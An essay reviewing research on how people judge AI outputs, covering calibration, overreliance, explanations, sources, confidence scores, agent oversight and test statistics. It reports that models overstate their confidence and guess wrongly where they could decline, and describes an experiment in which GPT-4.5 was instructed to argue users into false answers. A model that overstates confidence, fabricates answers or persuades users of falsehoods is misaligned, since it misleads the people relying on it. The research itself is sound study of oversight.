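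Matching a model's wording to its confidence also helps users only to the extent that the confidence is accurate. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time, and they were more overconfident on harder questions. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports that all eight models in one test were overconfident on average, by 10 percentage points for the best calibrated and nearly 60 for the worst. Both papers concern confidence that models state in words or numbers, whereas Steyvers and colleagues used internal probabilities.

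The three models in the experiments are now old. Newer models are right more often. This alone makes trusting users better calibrated, but it does not help them identify the remaining errors.

### From a few successes to the next task

Users also decide which jobs to give a model, usually after seeing it do only a few others. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the pattern behind these decisions the human generalisation function. It maps what a person has seen a model get right or wrong to their belief about how the model will do on another question.

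This function can make a better model perform worse in use. In one of their examples, two models can both do arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, and its users realise this. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, and its users conclude that it is good at mathematics in general. If people ask the first model 100 arithmetic questions, it gets them all right. If they ask the second 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, it gets a third of them wrong, although the first model would not have done better on any question.

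To study how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked survey participants to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. Participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. Most random pairs of questions did not change people's estimates, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would. BERT's predictions are sensible on the whole. For example, it predicts that a mistake in chemistry makes people doubt the model's answer about metabolism, and that a correct answer about a television sitcom does not affect their view of the model's arithmetic.

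Vafa and colleagues then compared these predicted beliefs with the actual answers of eight models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, which suits a user who needs only 50% confidence, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569. When the answers were weighted for a user who needs 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca scored best, at 0.392. The researchers conclude that people become overconfident about the most capable models after short interactions, and that this does harm where mistakes have serious consequences.

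The evidence for that reversal is weak, though the argument that a better model can do worse when people use it is sound. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, so it is roughly the average doubt people would have about those answers. This was 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. That difference is small for a calculation based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on BERT's predictions in place of people's own beliefs. The score also does not count actual decisions to use a model.

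*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) shows more directly how generalisation goes wrong. The researchers gave ChatGPT 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. It solved 82%, against 67% for an average person, but the problems that people found hard were no harder for it than the rest. The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance on particular problems and 222 others to predict a randomly chosen person's. Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that are hard for humans, though the effect was about half as strong as in predictions about people. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. That is reasonable when judging a person, since someone who cannot add is unlikely to be good at algebra, but it was misleading for this model.

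The models in both studies are from 2024 or earlier, but newer models are still uneven in this way. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six recent models 85 visual tasks, such as counting the faces inside a boundary. Three people averaged 96%. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which is strong at reasoning and coding, solved 3.5%. Someone who had watched Fable 5 write a working program would hardly expect such a low score. People may also be slow to learn that an AI's abilities are uneven. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI agent's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not.

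### What users learn from feedback

Experience with a system should correct such beliefs if the user finds out which outputs were wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, and participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

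In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the student on a question the student had felt unsure about. Students adopted its answer 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. The researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance. So the students learned from the adviser's record, but most of those whose adviser had been wrong all four times still adopted its answer.

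Feedback helped people judge which models to follow. Across the four experiments, people who received it followed a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, people followed the right model 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time. Talking with the model was a poor substitute for being told the answer. In the first experiment, the model succeeded in 76% of the final conversations when it argued for the truth and in 82% when it argued for a falsehood, a difference that could be due to chance. Arguing for the truth gave the model an advantage only with participants who were already very confident.

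Participants in the first experiment judged fairly well how often the adviser had been wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the frequency of its errors at 3.0 when it had always been right in the first four conversations, 4.6 when it had been right half the time and 5.6 when it had always been wrong. But they could not tell whether the always-wrong adviser had been honest. It had been instructed to mislead them, yet they rated that explanation (5.9) about as likely as honest mistakes (5.7).

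Advisers are rarely instructed to deceive, and the conversations averaged little more than a minute. But the feedback was better than most users ever get. People tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know. They may learn only years later whether career advice was bad, and even then they can't be sure it caused what went wrong.

People can misjudge when to rely on an AI system even if they see the result of each choice immediately. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 participants assign each of 60 mathematics problems to either a person or an AI system, and showed them after each one whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants ended up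 with this policy and 34% gave every problem to the AI. When the researchers presented the AI as a "black box", 73% ended up with the best policy and 15% gave every problem to the AI.

Bad luck can explain some of these mistakes. A participant who divided the 30 easy problems evenly between people and the AI would have about a one in six chance of seeing the AI do better, even though it was worse at them. But luck cannot explain why the human-like presentation led to more mistakes. Dreyfuss and Raux think this presentation encouraged participants to assume that whoever is better at hard problems is also better at easy ones.

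The large effect of early errors is partly justified. Suppose a new user thinks a system is right either 95% or 60% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. One correct answer raises the probability that the system is right 95% of the time from 50% to 61%, while one error lowers it to 11%. But the user may then stop using the system and never see the later successes that would correct a mistaken impression.

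Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents real exchanges in which Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice, had misunderstood the question. All the answers were equally useless, but some of the misunderstandings were human-like and others were bizarre. Of the parents who saw the human-like errors, 49% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the bizarre ones. Only 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second went on to use it. Most of Dewey's answers are highly useful, so many of these parents turned away from a good system because of a few unrepresentative failures.

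Users who feel familiar with a subject can still miss an AI system's errors. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people searched for information with a chatbot. When its first answer was wrong, those who considered themselves familiar with the topic were less likely to find the right one. So were those who trusted the chatbot more, although trust helped when the chatbot was right.

### Judging usefulness

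Users often care more about whether a system helps them than about how many of its answers are correct. Experienced users might seem well placed to judge this, since they do the work themselves. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested whether they are, using a randomised trial at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

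In one study, 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. Beforehand, the developers predicted that the tools would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that the tools had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Experts' predictions were even less accurate than the developers', with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning experts a cut of 38%.

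The developers estimated task times fairly well in general. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they used AI. But they misjudged how much the tools changed those times, which they could not observe directly. A developer who finishes a task with AI in 71 minutes doesn't see how long the same task would have taken without it. Believing that AI saved 20% means assuming the task would otherwise have taken 89 minutes, when the trial's average slowdown implies about 60.

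Some developers reported that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter. Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence either way on whether this ease explained the slowdown. Screen recordings show that when developers used AI, they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. A developer could get better evidence by tossing a coin before each task to decide whether to use AI, then recording how long the task took, but task times vary so much that it would take many tasks to detect a 20% difference.

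The slowdown itself is probably out of date. METR (2026) began repeating the trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the speedup. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026 but cannot say by how much.

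Their refusal shows how highly they valued the tools, but the first trial gives reason not to treat it as a measure of how much the tools helped. In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they had the earlier result in mind. If so, people can correct for the gap once they know about it, but the survey didn't measure actual gains, so it can't show whether the staff's lower estimates were more accurate.

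Users can misjudge the quality of their work as well as its speed. *Waypoint* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people who wrote code with an AI assistant introduced more security vulnerabilities than others but rated their code as more secure.

### Cues in everyday use

In most laboratory studies, participants use a system the researchers have chosen, for a task that matters little to them. For *Humans, AI, and Context*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) instead interviewed 20 regular users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The users ranged from beginners to experts, both in birds and in AI.

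Users of a bird identification app told Kim and colleagues that it was trustworthy and that they trusted it, but they checked its identifications and accepted only some of them. Their knowledge of birds and the situation both affected how they assessed the app. Kim and colleagues asked whether they would recommend it to a vet who needed to know the species of a sick bird, or rely on it in a game show with money at stake. In some high-stakes cases like these, users who trusted the app decided against recommending or relying on it.

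Merlin's users seem to judge more carefully than the people who judged trivia answers. They have often seen or heard the bird, so they have evidence of their own. They also chose the hobby and may enjoy the checking. But the interviews relied on users' accounts of what they do, and did not measure how many wrong identifications their checks caught.

Other everyday cues have less to do with whether an output is right. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* surveyed 526 students and employees at a German university that offered its own chatbot. The university had taken an existing language model and mainly changed the interface, adding its logo and colours. The 116 people who regularly used both this chatbot and ChatGPT trusted the university's version more, and thought it protected their privacy better and invented fewer facts.

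Users' view of the university chatbot's privacy had some basis, because the provider did not use the university's chats to train models. Their impression of its accuracy is harder to interpret. The chatbot may have made things up slightly less often because of a setting that makes the model's output less random. But users may also have been less alert to its errors, because its warning about mistakes appeared only on the login page, while ChatGPT's was always visible. The survey results can't be used to separate these explanations, because nobody varied the logo or the warning independently.

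### Work that users rarely check

In a quiz experiment, people have to judge every answer. Users of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, have to decide whether to check the work at all, and checking may take a long time. In one study that *Waypoint* cites, developers spent 22.4% of their working sessions on verification.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well people oversee such an agent. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said he checked the AI's work at first but stopped thinking about it once he knew it was doing well. Another began checking more carefully after the AI cited an article that did not exist.

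In the main experiment, 36 people who knew Python each used a coding agent to complete six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it failed an automatic check, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the other two it passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects for which there was a result. Their confidence was a poor guide to which defects they had missed. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 for the defects they fixed and 3.5 for those they missed. They also spent nearly twice as long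 on the defects they fixed. Users deciding whether to accept an agent's work may therefore do better to consider how carefully they checked it than how confident they feel.

More skilled programmers caught more of the hidden defects. Beginners caught 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, perhaps because frequent use teaches people little about errors they never notice.

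Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had really performed. They caught 28% of the hidden defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards, but their confidence barely changed. Practice could account for some of the improvement, since every participant received the feedback. A visible failure may also have made them more careful, but only briefly. When a hidden defect came directly after a task in which the automatic check had failed, participants caught 12 out of 24. When one correct task came in between, they caught 1 out of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

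As with the quizzes, people's confidence hardly distinguishes good work from bad. But these participants could run the code or reread the requirements, and those who took the time often found the defect. It is uncertain how far this applies at work. Each task involved a single function, and participants wore glasses that recorded where they looked, which probably made them more attentive than somebody who leaves an agent to work for an afternoon. Professional developers, however, have colleagues who review their code, and they have to deal with its faults.

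Missed errors also distort what users learn in the long run. Suppose an agent makes a hidden mistake in one task out of 20 and its user notices 39% of them. After 50 tasks, there is a 37% chance that the user has noticed no mistakes. For an agent that makes a mistake in one task out of 200, the chance is 91%. Many users of both agents will therefore notice no mistakes, even though one agent errs ten times as often as the other. If users noticed every mistake, the chances would be 8% and 78%, and a clean record would be much stronger evidence that an agent is reliable.

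It is sometimes hard to decide what counts as a mistake. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer and records its steps. The agent's built-in assumptions made its work hard to verify, and users' own criteria for a correct result were subjective and changed as they worked, so an answer key could not capture them. Agents that send emails or edit files can also do more than the user authorised. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) aimed to separate this problem from dissatisfaction with the result, in a study of 20 students who delegated everyday tasks.

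Companies cannot tell from the usual records how well their staff oversee agents. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a log of accepted and rejected outputs looks the same whether the reviewer examined each one or approved it unread. To tell the difference, someone has to independently check a sample of the accepted outputs, or plant known errors, as Dissanayake and colleagues did, and count how many the reviewer misses.

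## Do explanations and stated confidence help users judge better?

Developers usually try to help users judge an AI system's answers by including an explanation or a confidence level. Either can change how many answers users accept without helping them choose which ones to accept.

An explanation helps a user judge an answer only if explanations tend to look different when the answer is wrong. Suppose 80% of a system's answers are right, and a clear, fluent explanation accompanies 95% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. Seeing such an explanation should raise a user's confidence in the answer only from 80% to 81%. If just 30% of the wrong answers came with one, it should raise confidence to 93%. Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, and several research teams have produced explanations of wrong answers for their experiments just by asking a model for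 them.

### Explanations that users cannot check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could follow an explanation but could not solve the problem themselves. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

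Each of the five groups had 25 participants. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw the reasoning trace, the text the model generates before it answers, and a third saw a summary of the trace, which is roughly what the leading companies show their users. A second model wrote an argument for the answer for the fourth group and arguments on both sides for the fifth.

Palod and colleagues report accuracy, the share of all judgments that were correct, and recall, the share of right answers that participants accepted. Half of the answers were right, so accuracy is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers that participants rejected. When participants saw only the answer, they therefore rejected 2 × 53.8 − 60.9 = 46.7% of the wrong answers.

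| What participants saw | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 53.8% | 60.9% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 60.4% | 76.0% | 44.8% |
| Summary of the trace | 56.2% | 64.6% | 47.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 58.3% | 75.0% | 41.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 60.4% | 67.7% | 53.1% |

The rejection rates that follow from another of the paper's tables differ from these by about one percentage point at most.

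People were equally accurate with the reasoning trace and with the two-sided arguments, but they made different errors. The trace led them to accept many more of the right answers but reject slightly fewer of the wrong ones. With the two-sided arguments, they got somewhat better at both accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust, and that only two-sided arguments really help people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and it was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%, compared with 40.9% to 43.9% in the other conditions. They suggest that participants knew too little to judge an answer on its own, but if so, every kind of explanation helped a little. The trace also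 widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers as much as the two-sided arguments did, but it made people more willing to accept both.

The samples are too small to show which format is best. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of less than about 14 percentage points between two groups could plausibly be due to chance. No format changed the rejection of wrong answers by more than 7 points. The trace and the one-sided argument each increased the acceptance of right answers by enough that the effect is probably real.

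People judged answers poorly even with the best formats. If accepting a wrong answer is twice as bad as rejecting a right one, participants in all five conditions would have done better to reject every answer.

The two-sided arguments may have helped so little because the case against an answer was often generic. In one example, the model had correctly calculated an integral. The case against its answer listed mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, and a critic could say much the same about a wrong answer.

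Participants' sense that they understood the AI's reasoning was also unreliable. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them see how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written the argument afterwards. They said the same of the actual reasoning trace in only 56.5% of cases. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

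Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried another way of showing people more than one side in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. On questions where the model GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model got right, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 points. Where the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

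### Sources and contradictions

Before chatbots became common, Bansal and colleagues found in a 2021 experiment that explanations made people more likely to follow an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct (cited by Palod and colleagues).

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found the same with explanations from a language model, but also found cues that worked better. The 308 participants each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an AI that was right half the time. The researchers varied whether the AI's answers included an explanation and whether they included links to sources.

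When the AI gave neither an explanation nor sources, people agreed with 67% of its right answers and 78% of its wrong ones. They did worse than chance because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers to 78% and with wrong ones to 83%. Adding sources instead raised agreement with right answers to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68%.

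The sources were real and mostly accurate, so they often contradicted a wrong answer. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When people did click, they avoided the AI's error 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they didn't. Some of that difference may be because more careful people click more. Links can also mislead people who don't open them. Some participants wrote that an answer seemed more credible simply because it had sources, so invented or irrelevant sources might do harm.

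Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 for right answers did. For example, one answer stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is about half. People avoided the error 30% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 17% when it was consistent, so most people still accepted the wrong answer despite the contradiction. The contradictory explanations covered only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons.

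Kim and colleagues point out that sources alone are not always the best choice. If their participants' rates of agreement also held for an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would answer 69% of questions correctly with sources alone and 74% with sources and an explanation. They would do better with the explanation because they accept more answers when they see one, and most of the answers are right. Accepting every answer would get them 90%. When a system is usually right, a cue that only increases acceptance can improve people's results while making the system's errors harder to catch.

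### Making an answer cheaper to check

Two earlier papers suggest that explanations help when they make an answer easy to check. Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that an explanation is useful if it lets people verify the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that people verify only when doing so is easy enough. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a while by hand. But if a system answers "89 and 97", anyone can multiply them to check, and no explanation could make a wrong pair multiply to 8,633.

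The effort of checking matters because a check is only worthwhile if it saves more time than it takes. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong, and each mistake takes an hour to fix later. A check that always finds the mistake saves six minutes on average, so a sensible user will check if it takes two minutes but not if it takes twenty.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three ways of helping people check an AI's answers. Their 162 participants judged facts, such as where a study took place, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third had an explanation by a language model.

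| What participants had | Time per correct judgment | Accuracy | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The differences in accuracy could be chance, but the kinds of mistakes people made differed greatly. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, these figures imply that people accepted about 26% of the wrong answers with the full article, 19% with the paragraphs and 60% with the explanation. The paragraphs saved time without making errors harder to notice. Because they came from the article itself, they were unlikely to support an answer of "Alberta, Canada" if the study took place in Scotland.

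The explanations had no such constraint. Irons and colleagues asked the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes argued against a wrong one anyway. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. This gave participants good reason to rely on the explanations, so explanations from a model that was trying to find errors might do less harm. The paragraphs may be less useful for answers that summarised several parts of an article. People tended to judge those answers best with the full text, though its advantage over the paragraphs could be due to chance.

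People do not necessarily prefer the format that helps them most. In Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, 50 participants looked for errors in reasoning laid out in six formats. The most popular was a plan followed by its execution. With this format, people located 57% of the errors the researchers had planted and reported an error in 19% of the correct solutions. With plain step-by-step reasoning, they located 95.5% and raised false alarms 8% of the time. Each participant judged each format only once, so these percentages are rough. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, so they could spot errors by comparing versions, which ordinary users can't do because they have only one.

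In another approach, Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split questions into smaller ones and pass those it was unsure about to people. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on questions that required searching for facts. It did not rise on three tests of detecting deception, presumably because the model broke down the topic of a conversation, not the question of whether someone in it was being deceptive. Making answers easier to check helps when they have parts that people can check, but judgments about dishonesty may not have such parts.

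### Stated confidence

A system can also give users an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. The models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* overstated this likelihood by nine percentage points on average, but users cannot simply subtract nine points, because the error depends on how hard the question is.

The paper shows this by having models guess how long someone will live, given the person's sex and current age. Official life tables give the true probability that a guess is close enough. When a guess had to be within one year of the age at death, the models' stated confidence was 34%, but the true probability was under 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, their stated confidence was 81% and the true probability was 92%. The models were overconfident on the hard version and underconfident on the easy one, as people often are.

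The five reasoning models in the study, which write out their reasoning before answering, did much better. On this test, their confidence averaged 53.5% and their true chance of success 54.2%. For the six other models, the figures were 66.5% and 52.8%. The result suggests that language models are not inevitably overconfident, although all 11 models date from 2025 or earlier and life expectancy is an unusually well-defined subject.

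Part of the overconfidence comes from the training that turns models into assistants. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, examined six models before and after this training and found that it made them more accurate but worse calibrated. They also asked the models to rate their confidence in identical answers, shown either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked for the rating.

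Users could therefore get a lower estimate by presenting the model's answer as their own and asking how likely it is to be right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that this improves calibration. However, they asked about all four options of each multiple-choice question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. Anything that lowered confidence across the board would have looked like an improvement, even if the model became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

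### The limits of a confidence signal

Even perfectly calibrated confidence does little to help users decide which answers to trust if its AUROC is low, meaning that wrong answers often receive more confidence than right ones.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* simulates a model with an AUROC of 0.71, which has to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would withhold about 28% of them, and it would need an AUROC of about 0.95 to withhold less than 5%. Published methods mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

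The loss is so large because right and wrong answers have overlapping confidence scores. At an AUROC of 0.71, if we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the wrong one has the higher confidence up to 29% of the time. A threshold that excludes almost all the wrong answers therefore excludes many right ones. The size of the loss depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores for right and wrong answers each followed a bell curve with the same spread, such a threshold would discard more than 90% of the right answers at this AUROC.

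The paper itself proposes that models keep doubtful answers but word them as doubtful. A model would express certainty only if it would probably give the same answer when asked again. Users would not lose any correct answers, but they would have to decide what to do with the doubtful ones. The wording also could not warn them about errors the model makes consistently.

### What users do with a confidence score

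In a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, summarised by Palod and colleagues, confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust in the AI but did not make their decisions more accurate. Someone who has no idea of the answer should accept the AI's suggestion whether its confidence is 60% or 90%. The score helps only if the user can do something else with a doubtful answer, such as look it up or ask a colleague.

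Xu and colleagues tested whether stated confidence can be used to decide when a person should take over from an AI. They chose between GPT-5-mini's answers and people's answers based on the stated confidence of each. This raised accuracy only slightly, from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence did little to identify those questions because it was similar for right and wrong answers.

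More detailed scores may not help either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions with the help of a model that was right on half of them. Some saw no measure of the model's uncertainty. Others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or shading that showed how uncertain the model was about each word.

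None of these displays reliably improved accuracy. The shaded words made people agree with the model more often. A score for the whole answer or for each step made people less confident in their own answers but did not make them agree with the model more often. People who saw scores for each step also did less checking of their own, such as searching the web or opening the links provided. They may have treated the scores as a substitute for checking.

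One weakness of the shading is that it measures the model's confidence in its choice of word rather than in the fact. If the model gives "begins" and "starts" similar probabilities, the shading will mark the word as uncertain even though the choice doesn't affect the meaning. Villavicencio and colleagues also used typical methods of measuring uncertainty and did not select answers for which those methods worked well. Their results apply to ordinary confidence signals, and a signal that better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones might have improved accuracy.

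### Declining to answer

A model can also decline to answer, which is hard for a user to misread. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes AA-Omniscience, a test of this with 3,000 open questions. The test scores accuracy separately from "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guesses instead of declining when it can't answer correctly.

Leading models differ widely. In October 2026 the firm reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The amount of reasoning may also matter, since Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% at medium effort.

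For a user, the difference is large. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. If the first guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 40 instead of declining, about 28% of the answers it gives are wrong. If the second does so on 4% of them, fewer than 3% are wrong, so its users have much less need to judge individual answers. But a model can also achieve a low rate by declining too often, so the rate means little without the accuracy.

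Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. This does not contradict the simulation, which concerns a single model with fixed knowledge. GPT-6 Astra may be better at identifying questions it would get wrong, or it may have learned enough new facts to make up for the correct answers it loses by declining to answer more often.

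### Which cues improve discrimination?

A cue improves discrimination if it widens the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. If it changes both rates equally, it only makes people more or less willing to accept answers in general. The table shows the change in each rate, in percentage points, for the three experiments that allow the comparison. The figures for Irons and colleagues are estimated as above.

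| Cue | Compared with | Experiment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Answer alone | Palod and colleagues | +15 | +2 |
| Summary of the trace | Answer alone | Palod and colleagues | +4 | −1 |
| Argument for the answer | Answer alone | Palod and colleagues | +14 | +5 |
| Arguments for and against | Answer alone | Palod and colleagues | +7 | −6 |
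| Explanation | Answer alone | Kim and colleagues | +11 | +5 |
| Links to sources | Answer alone | Kim and colleagues | +6 | −10 |
| Retrieved paragraphs | Full article | Irons and colleagues | −7 | −7 |
| AI explanation | Full article | Irons and colleagues | +7 | +33 |

The best evidence for helping users tell right answers from wrong ones is for providing sources. Sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, in a much larger study than the one that tested two-sided arguments. One-sided explanations mainly increase acceptance, whether the answer is right or wrong. In the first two experiments, they increased it more for right answers, but Kim and colleagues report no reliable difference between the two increases.

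The explanations in the last row did far more damage, probably because participants in the study by Irons and colleagues would otherwise have had the article, while Palod's and Kim's would have had only the answer. An explanation may be slightly better than nothing but much worse than the evidence. The retrieved paragraphs made people more sceptical of both right and wrong answers, so their benefit was in saving time.

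Stated confidence can also help users tell right answers from wrong ones, but only as well as the signal it is based on separates them. A warning that appears on every answer cannot help users tell them apart, though it may usefully lead people to accept fewer answers from a system they trust too much. Developers can also train models to write answers that are easier to check. For designers who cannot change the model, the most promising step is to show the relevant source passage next to the answer, since most of Kim's participants never opened a link.

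## How accurately can outside evaluators judge a system?

Users mostly judge an AI system one answer at a time, in a few minutes. Outside evaluators, the people or organizations that test or audit systems they did not build, can run thousands of cases and spend months on them. They should therefore judge systems better than users do, but they can test only a small fraction of what a system will do, their tests may not resemble real use, and the developer largely decides what they are allowed to see.

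### What a clean record proves

Suppose an evaluator runs a system n times and sees no failures. The true failure rate, p, is probably low, but it need not be zero. If every trial has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluator wants the highest failure rate that could still plausibly have produced this record. By convention, "plausibly" means with a chance of at least 5%, so the bound is the p that solves

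(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p. Therefore n·p ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate at about 0.3%. At that rate, ten million uses would produce 30,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, but the test results alone can't rule out 30,000 failures.

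The 95% describes the test method, which would produce a clean result less than one time in 20 if the true failure rate were above 0.3%. The probability that this particular system's failure rate is below 0.3% also depends on what the evaluator knew beforehand. An evaluator who has seen several similar systems fail once in 500 uses should be less reassured by 1,000 passes than one who has seen them run for years without trouble.

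The upper bound on the failure rate falls slowly as testing grows. To get the possible failures in ten million uses down from 30,000 to 30, the evaluator needs a million trials without a failure, which is infeasible for long tasks. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, it used 38 of its hardest software tasks. Those tasks measured ability, but a safety test of the same size would be weak, because 38 trials without a failure leave a failure rate of nearly 8% possible. Testing also covers only the inputs somebody tried, whereas mathematical proof can sometimes cover every input of a given kind.

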